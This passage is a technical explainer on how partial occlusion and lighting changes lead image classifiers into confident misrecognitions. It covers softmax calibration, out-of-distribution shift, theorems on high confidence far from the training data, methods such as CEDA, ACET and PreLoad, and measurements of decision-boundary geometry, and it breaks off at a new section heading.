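# How Partial Occlusion and Lighting Changes Cause Confident Errors in Image Classifiers

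## Class boundaries, confidence and inputs unlike the training data

An image classifier is a computer program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "bus", "lorry" or "van". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which are layered mathematical functions whose internal numbers engineers adjust using many labelled pictures. They are used in phone photo albums, driver-assistance systems, wildlife cameras and medical screening tools. When something covers part of an object, or the light differs from the light in the training pictures, a classifier may return the wrong label and may also give it a high probability. This kind of error, a confident misrecognition, is harder to catch than other errors because the high probability gives the person or machine acting on the label no reason to check it.

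A person would still recognise a bus photographed at dusk with a wall hiding its rear half and an oncoming car's headlamps shining into the camera. A classifier might also label it "bus", or it might label it "lorry" with 97% or 35% confidence. The result depends on where the image falls among the examples the network learned from.

### How training places a boundary

*Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (Papyan, Han and Donoho, 2020) describes the usual design of an image classifier. The earlier layers of the network turn an image x into a list of numbers h(x), its features. These are the coordinates of a point in a feature space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. For each class, the final layer has a list of weights w and a constant b, which it uses to compute a raw score, or logit, w·h(x) + b. The network assigns the image to the class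 with the largest logit.

A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. If there are K classes with logits z₁ to z_K, the probability of class k is

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + e^{z_2} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

The probabilities are all positive and add up to 1. Training adjusts the numbers in all layers, in many small steps, to reduce a penalty called cross-entropy, which for each training picture is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. The penalty never reaches zero, because softmax never gives a probability of exactly 1. Engineers therefore often continue training after the network labels every training picture correctly, which raises the probabilities of the correct labels further.

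During this late phase, the features of pictures in the same class gather around their average, so buses form one cluster and lorries another. The classifier comes close to choosing the class whose average is nearest. Papyan and colleagues named this pattern neural collapse, and *Neural Collapse by Design* (2026) treats it as well documented in deep networks. The pattern applies to training pictures in datasets with equal numbers of examples per class. A new photograph may land inside a cluster, between two of them, or far from all of them.

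The class boundary between "bus" and "lorry" is the set of inputs at which these two classes tie for the largest logit. In feature space the boundary is flat, because the difference between the two logits is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. Under the nearest-centre rule, it lies halfway between the two class centres, at right angles to the line joining them. In pixel space the boundary can be very crooked, because the layers that map pixels to features bend and fold the space.

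Training fixes the class boundaries only where there are labelled examples. It penalises a boundary that puts a bus from the training set on the lorry side, but it doesn't constrain where the boundary runs in regions with no training pictures. The boundaries still divide the whole space, so every possible image, including a photograph of a teapot or a screen of random dots, lies in the region of some class (or exactly on a tie). Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, trace this to the networks' closed-set design, in which the output must be one of the known classes and one of them always has the highest probability. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give the example of a classifier trained only on cars and trucks, which may confidently label a dog as a truck if the dog happens to share the features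 that separate trucks from cars.

The half-hidden bus is a milder case, since "bus" is on the list. But suppose the network separates buses from lorries largely by a long row of side windows, and the wall hides most of the row. The remaining features may then place the picture on the lorry side of the boundary, perhaps far from it.

### Confidence and calibration

Confidence is the largest of the probabilities that softmax produces. It depends only on how far the top class's logit is above the other logits, so adding ten to every logit does not change it. At a class boundary, where two classes tie for the highest logit, confidence can be at most 50%. With two classes, the gap between the logits grows in proportion to the distance between the image's point in feature space and the boundary, and a gap of two gives a confidence of about 88%. The softmax formula does not take into account how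 many training images lie near that point.

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define a classifier as calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is correct, at every level of confidence. For example, of 100 predictions made with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be correct. To measure calibration, researchers sort predictions into bins by confidence and find the gap between each bin's average confidence and the share of its predictions that are correct. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin.

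Even a perfectly calibrated classifier makes confident errors. One in twenty of the labels it assigns with 95% confidence is wrong, so a single confident mistake does not prove bad calibration. Calibration is also an average over a particular mix of pictures. A classifier can be well calibrated on a collection made up mostly of pictures of unobstructed buses at noon, yet badly overconfident on the few taken at dusk.

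### When the picture changes and the right answer does not

The training distribution is the range of images from which the training examples came, and how frequently each kind occurs. An image is out-of-distribution, or OOD, if it comes from a different source or from different conditions. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of shift. In a covariate shift, the distribution of images, P(X), changes, but the relation between an image and its label, P(Y|X), stays the same. The bus at dusk is an example, because it is still a bus and the classifier has a "bus" label. In a semantic shift, the set of things to label changes. In image classification, this usually means that objects appear whose class was not on the training list, such as a tram shown to a classifier with no "tram" label.

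Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, use a similar case, a vision model trained on daytime images and then run at night. They draw the shift as a cloud of points moving towards a fixed boundary, the true one that a perfect classifier would draw. The learned boundary is also fixed, but it matches the true one only where the training examples constrained it. Rain or fog heavier than the designers expected can move the points in the same way, as can a camera fault that blurs the image.

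Papers differ on whether such images count as OOD. *COOkeD* (2025), a paper on detecting OOD images, lists lighting among the causes of covariate shift but counts shifted images as in-distribution, because a classifier ought to label them correctly. A detector built to that definition should accept the picture of the bus at dusk as in-distribution, although the picture is OOD by the broader definition.

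Occlusion, the hiding of part of an object by something between it and the camera, fits the idea of covariate shift with one complication. Kassaw, Luzi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion* that covering an object removes information, so even the best possible classifier may become less accurate. If a wall hides all of a bus except a strip of red bodywork, the image could equally show a fire engine. The sensible output is then low confidence spread over several classes. If the classifier confidently answers "fire engine", both the label and the high confidence are wrong. Severe darkness raises the same problem because it also removes information from the image.

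The network may already have seen partly hidden or dimly lit objects in training. COCO, a widely used collection of everyday photographs, contains cats partly covered by a suitcase, by a boot and by other cats. The shift is often in how frequent or severe such conditions are, rather than in their complete absence from training.

### Kinds of lighting change and kinds of occluder

"Lighting" covers several physical changes. Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) attribute a photograph's appearance to its composition, its environment and the camera sensor in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*. A wall in front of a bus is part of the composition, dusk is part of the environment, and the camera's response to dusk depends on the sensor.

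Scene brightness is the amount of light that falls on the objects, and fine detail disappears when it drops. The direction of the light determines which surfaces are bright and where shadows fall. A shadow cast across the side of a bus can create a sharp edge where the bus has none. Daylight and street lamps differ in colour, so white paint may look orange under a street lamp. Glare is light that enters the lens directly from a lamp or the sun, or by reflection from glass or a wet road. It washes out part of the picture, while the rest may stay clear.

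Exposure is how much light the camera records, and it can change while the scene stays the same. Three settings control it, each with a side effect. A higher sensor sensitivity (ISO) brightens the image but adds noise. A slower shutter admits more light but blurs whatever moves. A wider aperture also admits more light but narrows the range of distances in focus. Most cameras choose these settings automatically, and Baek and colleagues note that they are chosen to produce pictures that please people, which may not be the pictures that work best for a network. A camera can make dusk look almost as bright as noon, but a moving bus may be blurred.

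The easiest way to imitate a change of light in an experiment is to darken or brighten an image file, but this only alters the values the sensor has already recorded. It does not move shadows and cannot recover detail the sensor never captured.

Occluders can also be solid or diffuse. A wall or a parked van is solid and hides one connected piece of the object, leaving the rest whole. Fences and foliage are diffuse, so the object shows through many small gaps. A fence may hide less of the bus than a wall does, but it breaks up the outline everywhere and lays its own pattern over the whole vehicle. Kassaw and colleagues grade the amount of occlusion separately from the type, using three levels: no occlusion, up to half of the object hidden, or more than half.

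What covers the object also matters. If a suitcase covers part of a cat and "suitcase" is one of the labels, the picture contains real evidence for the wrong answer, which a grey square would not add. Researchers often use grey squares or pasted objects because they can choose the exact size and position and don't need anyone to label the result. Only a comparison can show how well these stand in for real walls and leaves.

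### Four outcomes when recognition fails

"The system failed to recognise the bus" can describe four different events.

| Outcome | What the system returns | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Confident wrong label | A wrong label with a confidence above some stated threshold | A photo album files a dog behind a garden fence under "cat", at 97% |
| Hesitant wrong label | A wrong label with low confidence | A plant app offers "maple" at 31% for a plane tree in deep shade, with "plane" close behind |
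| Missed detection | Nothing at all about the object | A doorbell camera sends no alert for a visitor half hidden by a hedge |
| Rejected image | No label, but a request for a new picture or for human help | A banking app refuses a photograph of a cheque because it is too dark |

Whether an error counts as confident or hesitant depends on the threshold. An error made with 92% confidence is confident under a 90% threshold but hesitant under a 95% threshold, so a count of confident errors means little unless the threshold is also reported.

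*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) notes that ordinary models always return a prediction, even when it is likely to be wrong, so rejection needs an extra mechanism. The simplest, set out in *Classification with Reject Option* (2025), is to refuse any image whose largest class probability falls below a threshold. Raising the threshold leads to more refusals, which the designer has to balance against the errors that still get through. The rule rejects low-confidence errors but lets through every error whose confidence is above the threshold, whatever the cause.

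Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish two reasons for a model to reject an input. Ambiguity rejection applies when the model cannot reliably tell the classes apart near that input, and a confidence threshold is a tool for this case. Novelty rejection applies when the input is too unlike the training examples, which a separate filter can check before the classifier runs. Bendale and Boult also distinguish refusing uncertain predictions from refusing unknown inputs, since an unfamiliar image can produce a very confident prediction.

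### Detectors and face matchers

A classifier labels an image as a whole, often after the image has been cropped around one object. A detector must also find the objects. It draws a box around each one and gives the box a label and a score. Nakaya, Higuchi and Ishida (2026), in *From internal representations to model improvement through prediction errors*, list the ways this can go wrong: a wrong class, a badly placed box, a duplicate box, a box around background, and a missed object. *TIDE* (2020), a toolbox for sorting such errors, counts a classification error only when a box overlaps a real object sufficiently but has the wrong label. Its "missed" category covers undetected objects that no misplaced or mislabelled box accounts for.

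A missed object has no box and therefore no confidence score, so any average over the boxes leaves it out. Detectors also commonly discard boxes with low scores, so the same half-hidden bus can be a low-confidence error for a classifier and a missed detection for a detector. Either error may lead to the same crash if a car should have braked, but the two are very different as evidence about confident misrecognition.

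Face recognition systems compare faces with each other rather than assigning them to a fixed list of classes. *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* (2026), published by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a policy organisation, explains the method. A network converts each face into a list of numbers, and the system computes how similar two lists are. In verification, it compares two images, such as a new photograph of a traveller and the one in their passport, and declares a match if the similarity exceeds a cutoff. In identification, it compares one image with a whole gallery and may return no match, a single match or a list of candidates for a person to examine. The people in the gallery need not have appeared in the training data, so the system uses the similarity cutoff, rather than class boundaries, to tell people apart.

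Patrick Grother, of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes this cutoff as a policy choice for the system's owner. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) defines a false positive as linking two different people, and a false negative as failing to link two images of the same person. A stricter cutoff reduces false positives and increases false negatives. A false positive with a high similarity score is the error most similar to a confident wrong label, but the two are only roughly comparable because a similarity score is not a probability. FAS warns that even when a system reports a confidence level for a match, that level may not correspond to the true chance that the match is right.

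### What each kind of evidence can show

A mathematical proof can establish that a given type of network must, or can, give high confidence on inputs far from its training examples. The proof holds for every network that meets its assumptions, but it does not establish how often a real photograph of a bus is that far from the training examples.

Measurements of trained networks can locate class boundaries and identify the features that move an image across them. These measurements describe only the networks tested, and a boundary close to an image matters in practice only if something ordinary, such as shade or a fence, moves the image toward it.

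Controlled experiments show causes most clearly because researchers keep the object fixed and vary the covering or the light. If the label changes, the variation caused it. These experiments are less realistic, however, because they use pasted squares instead of leaves or edited pixels instead of dusk. Many also report only accuracy, which does not separate high-confidence errors from low-confidence ones. Separating them requires the classifier's confidence in its wrong labels. A calibration figure gives only part of this information because it averages over right and wrong answers.

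Records from deployed systems document errors outside the laboratory and their consequences. Investigators can seldom isolate a cause from these records, because darkness, speed, a dirty lens and human inattention can all be present in one crash. They also cannot calculate an error rate without a count of the times the system worked. Unless the record includes the label and its score, they cannot tell whether the system classified a bus as a lorry or failed to detect it.

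## What theory says about confidence far from the training examples

A classifier with two features and two classes is small enough to work out by hand. Suppose feature a measures how strongly a picture shows a long row of side windows, and feature b how strongly it shows a cargo box. Pictures of buses cluster around the point (1, 0) and pictures of lorries around (0, 1). The classifier gives "bus" the logit 4a and "lorry" the logit 4b, and with only two classes the softmax formula depends on the difference between them:

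$$s = 4a - 4b, \qquad P(\text{bus}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s}}$$

The class boundary is the line where a equals b. Suppose also that dimming the light shrinks both features in proportion.

| Picture of a bus | Features (a, b) | Score s | Label and confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the open, in daylight | (1, 0) | 4 | Bus, 0.98 |
| A blank wall hides the windows | (0, 0) | 0 | Tie, 0.50 |
| A shipping container hides the windows | (0, 1) | −4 | Lorry, 0.98 |
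| Half the light | (0.5, 0) | 2 | Bus, 0.88 |
| One fifth of the light, with a constant of −1 added to s | (0.2, 0) | −0.2 | Lorry, 0.55 |

The blank wall hides the evidence for "bus" and adds none for "lorry", so the classifier returns 0.50. The container hides the same evidence but also registers as a cargo box, which puts the picture at the centre of the lorry cluster. The classifier then labels it a lorry with the same confidence it has for a real one. A container that left the windows visible would put the picture at (1, 1), which is another tie. The confident error therefore requires both hiding the windows and adding what looks like a cargo box.

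Dimming moves the picture in a straight line towards (0, 0). In the original model that line never crosses the boundary, so the label stays "bus" in any light and only the confidence falls. Most networks also add constants, called bias terms, to their scores. With a constant of −1, the label changes to "lorry" at a quarter of full light, but confidence in "lorry" reaches only 0.73 even in total darkness.

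In this linear model, misleading content causes confident errors, while errors from uniform dimming have low confidence. The dimming result holds only if the constant is small compared with the weights. If the score were s = 8a − 8b − 4, the model would still label the bus in daylight "bus" with 0.98 confidence, but it would also label a black picture "lorry" with 0.98 confidence. A single scaling factor also only roughly approximates real dusk.

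The constants, or bias terms, have the same effect in deep networks. Geng, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Scalar Invariant Networks with Zero Bias*, proved that a network without bias terms keeps its label when every pixel value shrinks by the same factor. Without these terms, the usual layers only multiply, add, or take maxima, so dimming a picture to one tenth of its brightness also reduces the logits to one tenth of their size. The order of the classes stays the same, but the softmax probabilities move closer together.

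Geng and colleagues also trained ordinary networks with bias terms and multiplied the test images' pixel values by smaller and smaller factors. A ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer network, correctly labelled 75.4% of photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes. That share fell to 66.7% at a quarter of the original pixel values and to 47.3% at a tenth. The version without bias terms stayed at 73.8% throughout. These accuracy figures don't show how many of the new errors were confident. Three standard designs all favoured some classes over others when given an entirely black image, as the toy model with a constant does. One of them did so heavily.

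### Why confidence tends to 1 along a ray

Brightening, unlike dimming, raises confidence. At twice the light, the toy bus moves to (2, 0) and the classifier's confidence rises to 0.9997. At ten times the light, the bus is at (10, 0), far from every training picture, yet the confidence is within 10⁻¹⁷ of 1.

Deep networks behave the same way, as Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, is an operation between layers that passes positive numbers through unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. For any given image, some units pass their input and the others output zero. As long as that on-off pattern stays the same, the network multiplies the input x by a fixed table of weights V and adds a fixed list of constants c. Its logits are therefore V·x +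 c, which is an affine function of x. The on-off patterns divide the space of all inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions with one affine function in each, so the whole network is piecewise affine.

The theorem concerns what happens when an input x is multiplied by a growing number α. For almost every x, there is a class k whose softmax probability p_k gets as close to 1 as one likes:

$$p_k(\alpha x) \to 1 \quad \text{as } \alpha \to \infty$$

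The proof has four steps.

1. The points αx form a ray, a straight line that starts at the all-zero input and runs outward for ever. Each region is convex, meaning that it contains the whole straight segment between any two of its points. A ray therefore cannot leave a region and later return to it.
2. There are finitely many regions and the ray visits each at most once, so it must enter a last region and stay there. From that point on, one affine function gives all the logits.
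3. In the last region, each class's logit changes at a constant rate as α grows. If one class has a higher rate than all the others, its lead over each of them grows without limit.
4. Softmax depends only on these leads. As they grow, the terms for the other classes shrink to nothing beside the winner's, and its probability tends to 1.

The third step requires that no two rows of V, each of which belongs to one class, be identical in any region. If two rows were identical, the gap between their classes would stay constant throughout that region. With distinct rows, ties occur only in exceptional directions, which is why the theorem covers "almost every" input. Hein and colleagues consider the condition very weak. They could hardly imagine a normally trained network violating it unless its output were constant, and if a network did violate it in one region, the theorem would not apply only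 to inputs in that region.

Adjusting the output afterwards does not help. A common correction for overconfidence divides all the logits by a fixed number, called a temperature, before applying softmax. The largest logit's lead over the others then grows more slowly but still without limit. Rejecting images below a confidence threshold also fails, because inputs far enough from the training examples pass any threshold below 1.

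The theorem covers fully connected, convolutional and residual networks with ReLU or its close variants. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) warn in *Exactness at Inference* that it does not automatically extend to the smooth alternatives that many networks now use, such as GELU. The GELU network they measured diverged on both the positive and negative sides, even though GELU itself approaches zero for large negative inputs and behaves like a straight line only for large positive ones.

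Layer normalisation rescales the numbers inside a network separately for each image, which limits the size of everything computed afterwards, including the logits. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024) point out in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* that confidence in such a network cannot tend to 1 far from the training examples. Batch normalisation does not limit the logits in this way, because it takes its scale from the training images. Even limited logits are a weak guarantee, since a gap of only five between two logits gives a confidence of 0.993.

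### A classifier whose confidence falls with distance

High confidence far from the data is a property of particular architectures, and Hein and colleagues proved the opposite result for an older design, the radial-basis-function (RBF) network. An RBF network compares a new input with stored training examples. Each example x_l contributes to the logit of class k an amount that dies away with distance:

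$$f_k(x) = \sum_{l} w_{kl}\, e^{-\gamma \lVert x - x_l \rVert^2}$$

The number γ controls how quickly the contributions fade. Far from every example, the contributions are all close to zero, so the logits are nearly equal and softmax gives each of the K classes a probability near 1/K.

The theorem specifies how far is far enough. Let r be the distance from the input to the nearest training example, and let A be the largest total difference between the weights of any two classes. Every class probability is within ε of 1/K whenever

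$$r^2 \ge \frac{1}{\gamma} \log\!\left(\frac{A}{\log(1 + K\varepsilon)}\right)$$

For example, with ten classes, γ = 1 and A = 10, every input more than about 2.2 units from the nearest training example gets a probability between 0.09 and 0.11 for each class.

An RBF network using the two toy features would still confidently label the bus behind the container "lorry", because the picture, at (0, 1), would be very close to the lorry examples. The guarantee of low confidence covers only inputs that resemble nothing in the training set. Hein and colleagues described a similar guarantee for neural networks as an important open problem.

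### Training a network to doubt noise

Adjusting the output cannot remove the problem, so Hein and colleagues changed the training. Their first method, confidence enhancing data augmentation (CEDA), fills half of every training batch with noise images and penalises the network for any confidence above the minimum on these images. They made the noise by shuffling the pixels of training images or drawing pixel values at random, then blurring the result and stretching its contrast.

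Their second method, adversarial confidence enhancing training (ACET), also searches near each noise image for an image that gets high confidence, then penalises that confidence. The search can change each pixel by up to 0.3, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. Without this search, a network can learn to give low confidence to the noise images themselves but still give high confidence to others very close to them.

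The table gives the average confidence of three networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The lowest possible confidence with ten classes is 0.100.

| Test images | Ordinary training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test photographs | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| Noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |
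| Photographs of house numbers | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs (other objects) | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |
| Photographs of classrooms | 0.738 | 0.735 | 0.745 |

Both methods removed the confidence on plain noise, and ACET also removed nearly all of it on altered noise. Neither method reduced accuracy. The error rate on CIFAR-10 was 8.87% with ordinary training and with CEDA, and 8.44% with ACET. Confidence also fell sharply on house numbers, but it barely changed on the two collections most like the training photographs. Hein and colleagues did not test occluded or dimmed objects. A half-hidden or shaded bus looks far more like an ordinary photograph than like noise, so these results give little reason to expect either method to lower the confidence of errors on such pictures.

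ACET does not overturn the theorem either. When the researchers multiplied random noise images by increasing factors, each network's confidence reached 99.9% every time. For CIFAR-10, the typical factor needed was 8.1 with ordinary training and 45.3 with ACET. For a network trained on handwritten digits, ACET raised the typical factor from 1.5 to about 3 × 10¹⁵.

### How far a photograph can travel

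No camera can produce most of those inputs, because pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, usually written as 0 and 1. If the brightest pixel in a photograph of a bus has the value 0.8, multiplying the image by more than 1.25 pushes that pixel out of range. Multiplying a random noise image by 8.1 would push about 88% of its pixels above the maximum. Hein and colleagues state that their proof applies only to an unbounded input space, whereas pixel values are bounded.

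Networks can still be highly confident on meaningless images when pixel values stay within the valid range. When the researchers clipped their brightened noise back into that range, the ordinary CIFAR-10 network gave more than 95% confidence to 99.9% of the images, compared with 3.4% for the network trained with ACET. The theorem does not predict this result, which was measured on particular networks using noise images.

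Shade and occlusion fit the theorem's conditions even less well. Dimming multiplies pixel values by a number below 1, which moves an image inward along the ray, but the proof covers only what happens far out. Occlusion replaces some valid pixel values with other valid ones rather than moving the image along the ray. The result is an ordinary photograph, for example of a container with part of a bus behind it. Such an image can be rare in the training data without being "far away" in the proof's sense.

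The distinction between these two meanings of "far" is central to *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, by Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021). They use the word for unfamiliar kinds of image with normal pixel values, and they argue that diagrams with two input dimensions are misleading about such images. In these diagrams, moving outward always takes a point deeper into some class's region. In a deep network, the later layers respond mainly to patterns that help distinguish the training classes. An unfamiliar image usually contains few of those patterns, or has them in odd combinations, so its features tend to be weak.

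Weak features lower confidence for a reason visible in the logit formula. If z is the list of features and w the list of weights for a class, then apart from any constant

$$w \cdot z = \lVert w \rVert \, \lVert z \rVert \cos\theta$$

where θ is the angle between the two lists. Shrinking the length of z shrinks all the logits together, which has the same effect as raising the temperature. The bus behind the blank wall, at (0, 0), is the extreme case.

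In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that predictions moved towards a constant output as the test data became easier to tell apart from the training data. They tested this on eight datasets, mostly of images. The constant was close to the best prediction possible without using the input, which for a classifier is the frequency of each class in training. In smaller networks that they examined layer by layer, rotated or noisy images produced progressively weaker signals in the later layers, until the bias terms largely determined the output.

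This is consistent with the black-image result of Geng and colleagues. Kang's team calculated what the output would be if the signal vanished near the end of the network. With a black image, the bias terms of every earlier layer also affect the output, and together they can push it toward some class.

Confidence tends to fall on average as inputs move further from the training examples, but it can remain high. The ordinary network in the table above had an average confidence of 0.800 on house numbers, which belonged to none of its ten classes. That is lower than its 0.949 on familiar photographs but far above the 0.100 it would have if it assigned equal probability to every class. Kang and colleagues also report exceptions to this tendency, including adversarial inputs, which someone has deliberately altered to cause an error.

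Pearce and colleagues found that when classifiers gave unfamiliar images high confidence, the images' features often overlapped with those of the training classes. This overlap explained more of the high confidence than extrapolation into regions without training examples did. In the toy model, the container at (0, 1) is a case of overlap, and the over-bright bus at (10, 0) is a case of extrapolation. The study tested images of unfamiliar classes, not occluded objects, so the parallel with occlusion is only suggestive.

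### Absorbing far-away inputs with an extra class

An obvious remedy is to add a class meaning "none of these" and train it on miscellaneous outside images. By itself this does not escape the theorem, because the new class has an ordinary logit and any of the original classes may still outgrow it along a given ray. Rashid and colleagues changed how the extra logit grows. Their method, PreLoad, squares each feature before weighting it and allows only positive weights:

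$$z_{\text{extra}} = w_{\text{extra}} \cdot h(x)^2 + b, \qquad w_{\text{extra}} > 0$$

where h(x) is the list of features. The other logits grow at most in proportion to the features, so if the features keep growing, the squared term must eventually overtake them. The researchers proved that no original class can then reach a confidence of 1 in the limit, whatever the network. For ReLU networks, under a condition like the one in the original theorem, they proved that the extra class wins along almost every ray.

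In the toy model, an extra class with the logit a² + b² − 3 lets the classifier reject the over-bright bus but not the bus behind the container. The over-bright bus, at (10, 0), has a "bus" logit of 40 and an extra logit of 97. The bus behind the container has a "lorry" logit of 4 and an extra logit of −2, so the classifier still labels it "lorry" with 0.98 confidence.

Rashid and colleagues tested PreLoad on random noise multiplied by 10,000. They set each detector to accept 95% of familiar images and counted how many outside images it also accepted. Standard networks accepted between 99.4% and 100% of the far-away noise on five datasets, and PreLoad accepted none. On more realistic outside images, a network trained on CIFAR-10 accepted 51.1% with standard training and 6.0% with PreLoad. But a network with a plain "none" class, trained on the same outside images without the squared features,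 accepted 5.7%. Most of the improvement on realistic images therefore appears to come from the outside examples, while the squared features help with extreme inputs that no photograph would produce.

An extra class can also lead the classifier to reject covered or shaded objects that it should recognise. For example, it might assign a picture of a bus at dusk to the extra class. Rejecting the image is usually safer than confidently labelling it "lorry", but it is still an error because the correct label is "bus".

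### Saturation away from the boundary

Softmax has a further weakness that does not require enormous inputs. As an image moves away from a class boundary, its confidence soon gets so close to 1 that it can hardly change. Akhavan Attar, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Softmax Is Not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)*, express this through the rate at which the top probability p responds to its own logit:

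$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial z} = p\,(1 - p)$$

Confidence p rises with the classifier's score at a rate of 0.25 when p = 0.5, but only about 0.01 when p = 0.99. An image far enough from the decision boundary to get 0.99 therefore gets practically the same confidence as one ten times as far away. One example comes from a network trained on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. The network labelled one photograph correctly with a confidence of 1.0. It mislabelled another with a confidence of 0.998 and ranked the correct class 27th, so no practical confidence threshold would accept the first label and reject the second.

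The logits still differed. Akhavan Attar and colleagues recommend negative free energy, which is the logarithm of the sum of e^z over all class logits z and is close to the largest logit. Unlike confidence, it does not level off. For the two photographs it was 32.49 and 14.08, a difference that is easy to detect.

Their explanation assumes that the largest logit grows in proportion to the distance from the boundary. The ReLU theorem does not establish this, and it is not true in general. In the toy model, the point (1, 1) lies exactly on the boundary, yet its negative free energy is 4.69, higher than the 4.02 of an ordinary bus in the open. The bus behind the container also gets 4.02. Free energy retains information that softmax discards, but it cannot recover a distinction that the features have already lost. The measure also keeps rising far along a ray, so an absurd input there looks more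 familiar than any real one. Rashid and colleagues found this failure in practice when a detector trained with an energy score accepted all of the far-away noise on four of their five datasets.

### The frequency of real errors

None of these results shows how often shade or coverings cause errors. In the ReLU theorem, "almost every input" refers to directions in the space of all possible pixel values, and images along nearly all of those directions look like noise. Photographs of buses occupy a tiny part of that space, and the theorem gives no frequencies within that part.

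The rate of confident errors depends on how close ordinary photographs lie to a class boundary and on how far, and in which direction, everyday shadows and fences move their features. A hedge might move the toy bus's features to (0, 0), where the classifier has low confidence, or near (0, 1), where it is confidently wrong. The outcome depends on which features the network learned to associate with lorries, and only tests on trained networks can establish that.

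## Measurements of where trained boundaries lie and what they respond to

The toy classifier's boundary can be drawn on graph paper, but the boundaries around a CIFAR-10 photograph can't, because the photograph is a point with 3,072 coordinates (32 × 32 pixels, with three colour values each). In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) instead searched outward from such points. They started from 100 test images, ten from each class, that the networks all labelled correctly before any change.

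### Distance to the nearest boundary

The method has three steps.

1. A search program looks for the smallest change to the pixel values that makes the network return a different label. This gives the direction of the nearest boundary point and its distance.
2. The program then looks for the smallest label-changing alteration at right angles to the first. It repeats this, keeping each new direction at right angles to all the earlier ones, until it has 50 directions.
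3. The researchers pick 100 random mixtures of the directions found so far and locate the point where each one crosses the boundary.

The third step checks whether the boundary comes close only along a few narrow spikes. Distance is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, with pixel values from 0 to 1. The search is approximate, so the nearest boundary may be slightly closer than measured.

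Paiton and colleagues compared ordinary training with adversarial training, which teaches a network to keep the right label for training images altered to push it towards a wrong one. The table gives each network's accuracy after changes of a given length along the first and tenth directions.

| Length of change | Ordinary, 1st direction | Ordinary, 10th direction | Adversarial, 1st direction | Adversarial, 10th direction |
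|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.3% | 95.3% | 90.8% | 90.8% |
| 0.1 | 51.4% | 83.8% | 86.3% | 90.8% |
| 0.25 | 1.9% | 10.5% | 79.9% | 90.8% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 65.4% | 87.2% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 36.3% | 73.6% |

A change of length 0.25, spread evenly over 3,072 values, alters each by about 0.0045, roughly one step on the 256-step scale that image files use. Changes of this length were enough to alter nearly every label the ordinary network gave. The boundary was only a little farther away in the tenth direction than in the first. In directions between the chosen ones, the distance to the boundary grew smoothly and ever more slowly as the researchers added dimensions, with most of the growth in the first few. This counts against an older idea that such errors occur in isolated pockets or sharp spikes.

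A single flat boundary would run parallel to every direction at right angles to the shortest route from the image, and would never meet any of them. For the boundary to be close in 50 such directions, it must bend around the image, or the boundaries of several classes must pass nearby. Paiton and colleagues found evidence of both. At every point they measured, the boundary curved toward the image in some directions and away from it in others, and the 50 directions often led to more than one wrong class.

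Adversarial training moved the boundaries outward and flattened them. Architecture mattered much less. After ordinary training, a ResNet-50 and a much larger WideResNet-70-16 had nearly the same distances. After adversarial training, the larger network's boundaries were somewhat further away, but this gap was small compared with the gap between the two kinds of training. Higher test accuracy did not mean more distant boundaries, since the network with the higher accuracy in the table has the closer ones.

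### Why shade may not cross a nearby boundary

The search picks its directions because they lead to the boundary. Dusk does not. Suppose the boundary is locally flat and lies at distance d along the shortest route. An image moving at an angle θ to that route has to travel

$$\frac{d}{\cos\theta}$$

before its label changes. Two directions chosen at random in 3,072 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.018, which turns a distance of 0.25 into one of 14. An image with pixel values around 0.5 is only about 28 units from complete blackness, so along a typical direction the light would have to fall by half. Dimming is not a random direction, and its real angle to the shortest route could be better or worse than this.

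Darkening the same image by a tenth moves it about 2.8 units, eleven times the distance that made the ordinary network fail. But when Geng and colleagues dimmed images to a quarter of their original pixel values, a ResNet-50 kept most of its correct labels. The distance an image moves therefore predicts little about whether a network will misclassify it unless the direction is also known.

Fifty directions are also fewer than 2% of the 3,072 available. Even within those fifty, as many as 60% of the random mixtures for the ordinary network met the boundary only at pixel values below black or above white, which no real image can have. Paiton and colleagues left these mixtures out of their distances. For a network trained on handwritten digits, the share of such mixtures reached 90% in a set of six directions.

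The study also did not measure confidence, so it does not show how quickly confidence in the wrong label rises beyond the boundary. Researchers have to know which image properties the network's features respond to before they can find out whether a shadow or a fence moves an image across the boundary.

### Texture and shape

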